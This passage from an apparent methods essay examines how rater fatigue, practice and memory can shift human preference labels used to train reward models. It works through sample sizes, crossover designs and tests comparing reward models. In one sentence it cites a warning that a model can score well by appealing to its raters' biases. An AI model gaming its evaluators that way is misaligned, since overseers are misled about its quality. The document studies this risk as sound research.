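Repeating a pair keeps the material identical, whereas random assignment only makes it similar on average. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) spread ten sessions over two weeks in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In their larger experiment, people departed from their usual answer about 13% of the time on three controversial choices, but less than 1% of the time on three easy ones. Pairs with an obvious winner would therefore rarely reveal a small shift in taste. Most repeated items should be close calls, with a few obvious ones to check for a loss of sensitivity β.

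Removing hasty answers would not get rid of these changes. On one controversial choice, people took 9.1 seconds on average to give their usual answer and 13.7 seconds to give the other one.

A rater may also change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a main round of similar work and were significantly faster the second time. To separate practice from fatigue, the developer can have a rater label every pair twice, once rested and once tired, with half of the pairs labelled rested first and the other half tired first.

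Suppose that practice lowers how often raters choose the longer reply by 2 percentage points between the two occasions, and that fatigue raises it by 3. The rate will rise by 1 point for pairs that raters judge first when rested and again when tired, and fall by 5 points for pairs they judge in the opposite order. Half the difference between these changes is the effect of fatigue, 3 points, and their average is the effect of practice, −2 points.

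Raters who remember an earlier answer may repeat it. Both kidney studies swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their characteristics. A developer can swap the replies, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, but can't shuffle the text inside them. A reply with a joke or a strange mistake is also easier to remember than a list of numbers. Memory makes the two answers more alike, so it is more likely to hide an effect than create one. If raters repeated a remembered answer on a fifth of the pairs, a 3-point shift would look like 2.4 points.

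The gap between ratings of the same pair must be long enough for raters to forget, but short enough that their tastes don't change for other reasons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used three days. Keswani and colleagues found that statistical models of one person's choices agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), even within two weeks. For close pairs scattered among many new ones, a gap of three days to two weeks seems reasonable, though this is a guess. Asking raters afterwards which pairs they recognised would help to check it.

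### How many labels a small shift requires

Suppose the developer wants to know whether fatigue raises the choice of longer replies from 50% to 53%. The number of independent labels needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.53. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The formula gives about 4,350 labels per condition, or 8,700 in total.

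However, labels from the same rater are not independent. If each condition has different raters and each rater provides 100 labels, a within-rater correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed, to 8,700 per condition.

Even that may be optimistic. Andersson and colleagues planned their study assuming a correlation of 0.05 among one nurse's decisions. In the data, it ranged from 0.003 for the use of personal defaults to 0.063 for urgency ratings. The seven students who chose between AI-written stories are a closer comparison. The spread in their preferences for the reasoning model's stories corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, although seven people can give only a rough estimate.

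| Within-rater correlation | Example | Labels per condition | Raters per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Nurses' use of defaults, overlapping shifts | 5,600 | 56 |
| 0.01 | Assumed above | 8,700 | 87 |
| 0.056 | Nurses' urgency ratings, overlapping shifts | 28,500 | 285 |
| 0.08 | Students choosing between stories | 38,800 | 388 |

Spreading the work across more raters reduces the total number of labels needed. At a correlation of 0.08, about 11,000 labels per condition would be enough if each rater made only 20, but the developer would need around 550 raters for each condition.

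### Comparing raters with themselves

This problem mostly disappears if every rater works in both conditions. A rater's lasting preference for long replies then affects both sets of labels and cancels out when they are compared. If fatigue affects everyone equally, 44 raters are enough, each giving 100 labels per condition.

Raters may respond differently, though. A late shift might suit an evening type and tire a morning type, as the die-roll results for larks and owls suggest. If the effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of τ, and each makes m labels per condition, the number of raters needed is about:

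7.85 × (0.5/m + τ²) / 0.03²

| Spread of the effect between raters (τ) | Raters needed, 100 labels per condition each | Raters needed, 1,000 labels per condition each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 5 |
| 5 points | 66 | 27 |
| 10 points | 131 | 92 |

With a spread of 10 points, collecting ten times as many labels per rater reduces the number of raters needed by less than a third. The extra labels make the estimate of each person's response more precise, but the average over all raters still depends on which people took part.

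Medical researchers face the same loss in cluster crossover trials, in which each hospital or clinic uses both treatments at different times. In one scenario in *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026), the best design had 81% power when results from the same cluster in different periods were 80% as strongly correlated as results from the same period. Power fell to 69% when they were only 50% as strongly correlated. One bad night could similarly weaken the correlation between a rater's results in different periods, so it is better to spread each condition over several days.

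The developer can simply calculate one difference per rater and test the average with a t distribution, which accounts for the small number of raters. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) includes a version of this method for two-period trials.

Repeating the same pairs in both conditions can further reduce the number of labels needed. If fatigue affected everyone equally and raters gave the same answer 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, labelling about 2,800 pairs twice would be enough, which takes 5,600 labels instead of 8,700.

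If a company can assign each rater to only one shift, it could first have everyone label a batch under the same conditions as a baseline. A formula in *Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials* (2020) multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the baseline and later averages. With r = 0.7, the main experiment would need about half as many labels, though the reduction in the paper's own example is only 4%.

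### Reward models trained on different hours

Even a clear change in the labels might not affect a reward model trained on them. To check, the developer can train one reward model on labels from early in each shift and another on labels from late in each shift, then compare how the two score a fixed set of new reply pairs. The developer can test the effect of local hour the same way, by training one model on day labels and another on night labels.

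*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) is a precedent for splitting labels by a characteristic of the raters. It fine-tuned language models on ratings from different social groups. The model trained on liberals' ratings did 5 percentage points better on measures of emotional awareness and toxicity than the one trained on conservatives' ratings. But those ratings came from different people, so any gap between the same group's early and late labels could be much smaller.

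Both reward models must start from the same language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that, given 16 replies, reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different replies more than half the time. Even reward models trained under identical conditions differ by chance. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), the scores that ten such models gave a single reply typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20.

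Part of that variation was a constant that raised or lowered all of a model's scores, so the developer should compare the score difference within each pair. These differences still varied, much more for chat than for reasoning. The ten models in a similar experiment from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shared one language model and had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Reward models that a developer trains in full may vary more.

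Boerstler and colleagues illustrate how disagreement between sessions can overstate changes in a person's preferences. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session about who should get a kidney, then compared the models' predictions on 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. But when a simulated person applied one fixed rule in every session, the models still agreed on only 89%. More than half of the disagreement could therefore come from fitting each model to so few choices. The share may be higher, because a real person with constant preferences still wavers on close calls, and the simulated person never did.

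Random splits of the real labels provide a better benchmark. For each shift, the developer randomly assigns the early labels to one of two groups and the late labels to the other. The developer then trains a reward model on each group, measures the gap between the models, and repeats the process many times. Every split has the same raters in both groups and a similar mix of prompts.

Matching the raters keeps lasting differences between them out of the measured effect of fatigue. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), for example, one of four raters judging the logical relationship between pairs of sentences chose "neutral" more often than the others.

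Suppose the late model's reward margin for the longer reply is 0.12 larger than the early model's, a gap that corresponds to a shift in preference from 50% to 53%. If the gaps from 1,000 random splits have a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 16 will be at least this large in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This test is less sensitive than counting choices directly. With 4,350 labels in each group, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.043. If randomness in training raises the standard deviation to 0.05, power falls from 80% to about 67%. But the test measures the scores that reinforcement learning will use, and it can show which topics those scores differ on.

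If each rater's working hours and items were assigned at random, a gap between the reward models well outside the range produced by random splits means that time spent working changed what the models learned. Boredom, sleepiness or practice within the shift could each explain the change. The gap also doesn't show which reward model is better.

Finding no gap is harder to interpret. The effect may be absent or too small to detect, or opposite effects in different raters may have cancelled out. The developer can measure the test's sensitivity by adding a known shift to the labels. For example, if the longer reply wins 50% of late comparisons, reversing 6% of the late labels that favored the shorter reply would raise that share to 53%. If the test usually misses a shift of this size, finding no gap is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

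### Why held-out labels can miss the bias

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts labels kept out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't expose a bias if the held-out labels come from the same affected raters.

In the earlier example, a night team chose the cautious reply to borderline prompts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for day raters. A reward model that always scored the cautious reply higher would match 60% of the night team's held-out choices. A model that favored neither reply would match about 50%, so the developer would choose the biased model.

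Consistent labels don't rule out fatigue either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly divided its human labels into random halves and found reliability of about 0.97 between them. If everyone had worked late, both halves would have been biased in the same way. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, has the same limitation. In simulations, it gave the same kind of results whether or not the people and the AI judge shared a bias.

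*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a model can also score well by appealing to its raters' biases if the same people supply both its training data and its evaluations. Holding out labels from every shift and reporting accuracy separately for each would reveal a difference between shifts, but not a bias common to all of them.

### Corrections and the choice of a reference state

If the experiment finds an effect, the developer can weight the labels by hour. Giving every hour equal weight would hold the contribution of a night-time lean constant but not remove it. Dropping the night labels would remove it, but that assumes the daytime choices are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting inconsistent raters improves reward models, and the same uncertainty applies to dropping or weighting labels by hour.

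Another option is to give the reward model time on task as an input during training and fix it at a reference value afterwards. The model must be able to change the weight it gives to features such as length as time on task increases, because a time term that added the same amount to both replies' scores would cancel out. In the invented log, the weight on length began at 0.20 and rose by 0.05 an hour. Fixing time at zero would give a weight of 0.20, while fixing it at the average of two hours would give 0.30 and leave the bias in place. But zero is not necessarily best, since raters may still be settling into the task at the start.

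Relabelling replaces the suspect labels with new ones collected at a chosen time of day. At $1.30 each, 4,350 replacements would cost about $5,700. The developer should relabel a whole batch or a random sample of it. If the developer relabelled only the pairs in which the longer reply won, some close calls would change by chance, so the longer reply's share of wins would fall even if nobody had been tired.

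All three corrections require a decision about which state is the right one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask "whose preferences, in what state, define alignment?" The kidney study shows why choices alone can't answer that question. Nearly half of the 404 participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer patient characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues say that mental fatigue might explain this, in which case the earlier choices deserve more weight. But the later choices deserve more weight if participants were instead working out what mattered to them, which is also possible. The researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

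For factual questions, gold items (questions with known answers) can help a developer decide whether to use rested or tired raters as the reference. If rested raters notice a dangerous dosage error more often, the developer has good reason to choose them. Questions of taste have no correct answer to check against, and a tired rater could sometimes be the better guide. For example, a rested rater at 10:00 may like a four-paragraph reply about reheating rice, while a tired user at 22:00 wants two sentences. A developer could reasonably rely on rested raters for accuracy and collect ratings of length at the hours when people use the product.

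Judgements about harm are harder, because users' wishes don't settle them and experts may disagree. The developer could show raters their own conflicting choices and ask which one they stand by, and why. Asking raters when they are rested would again favour the judgements they make when rested, so the developer should say openly that preferring those judgements is a choice about values.
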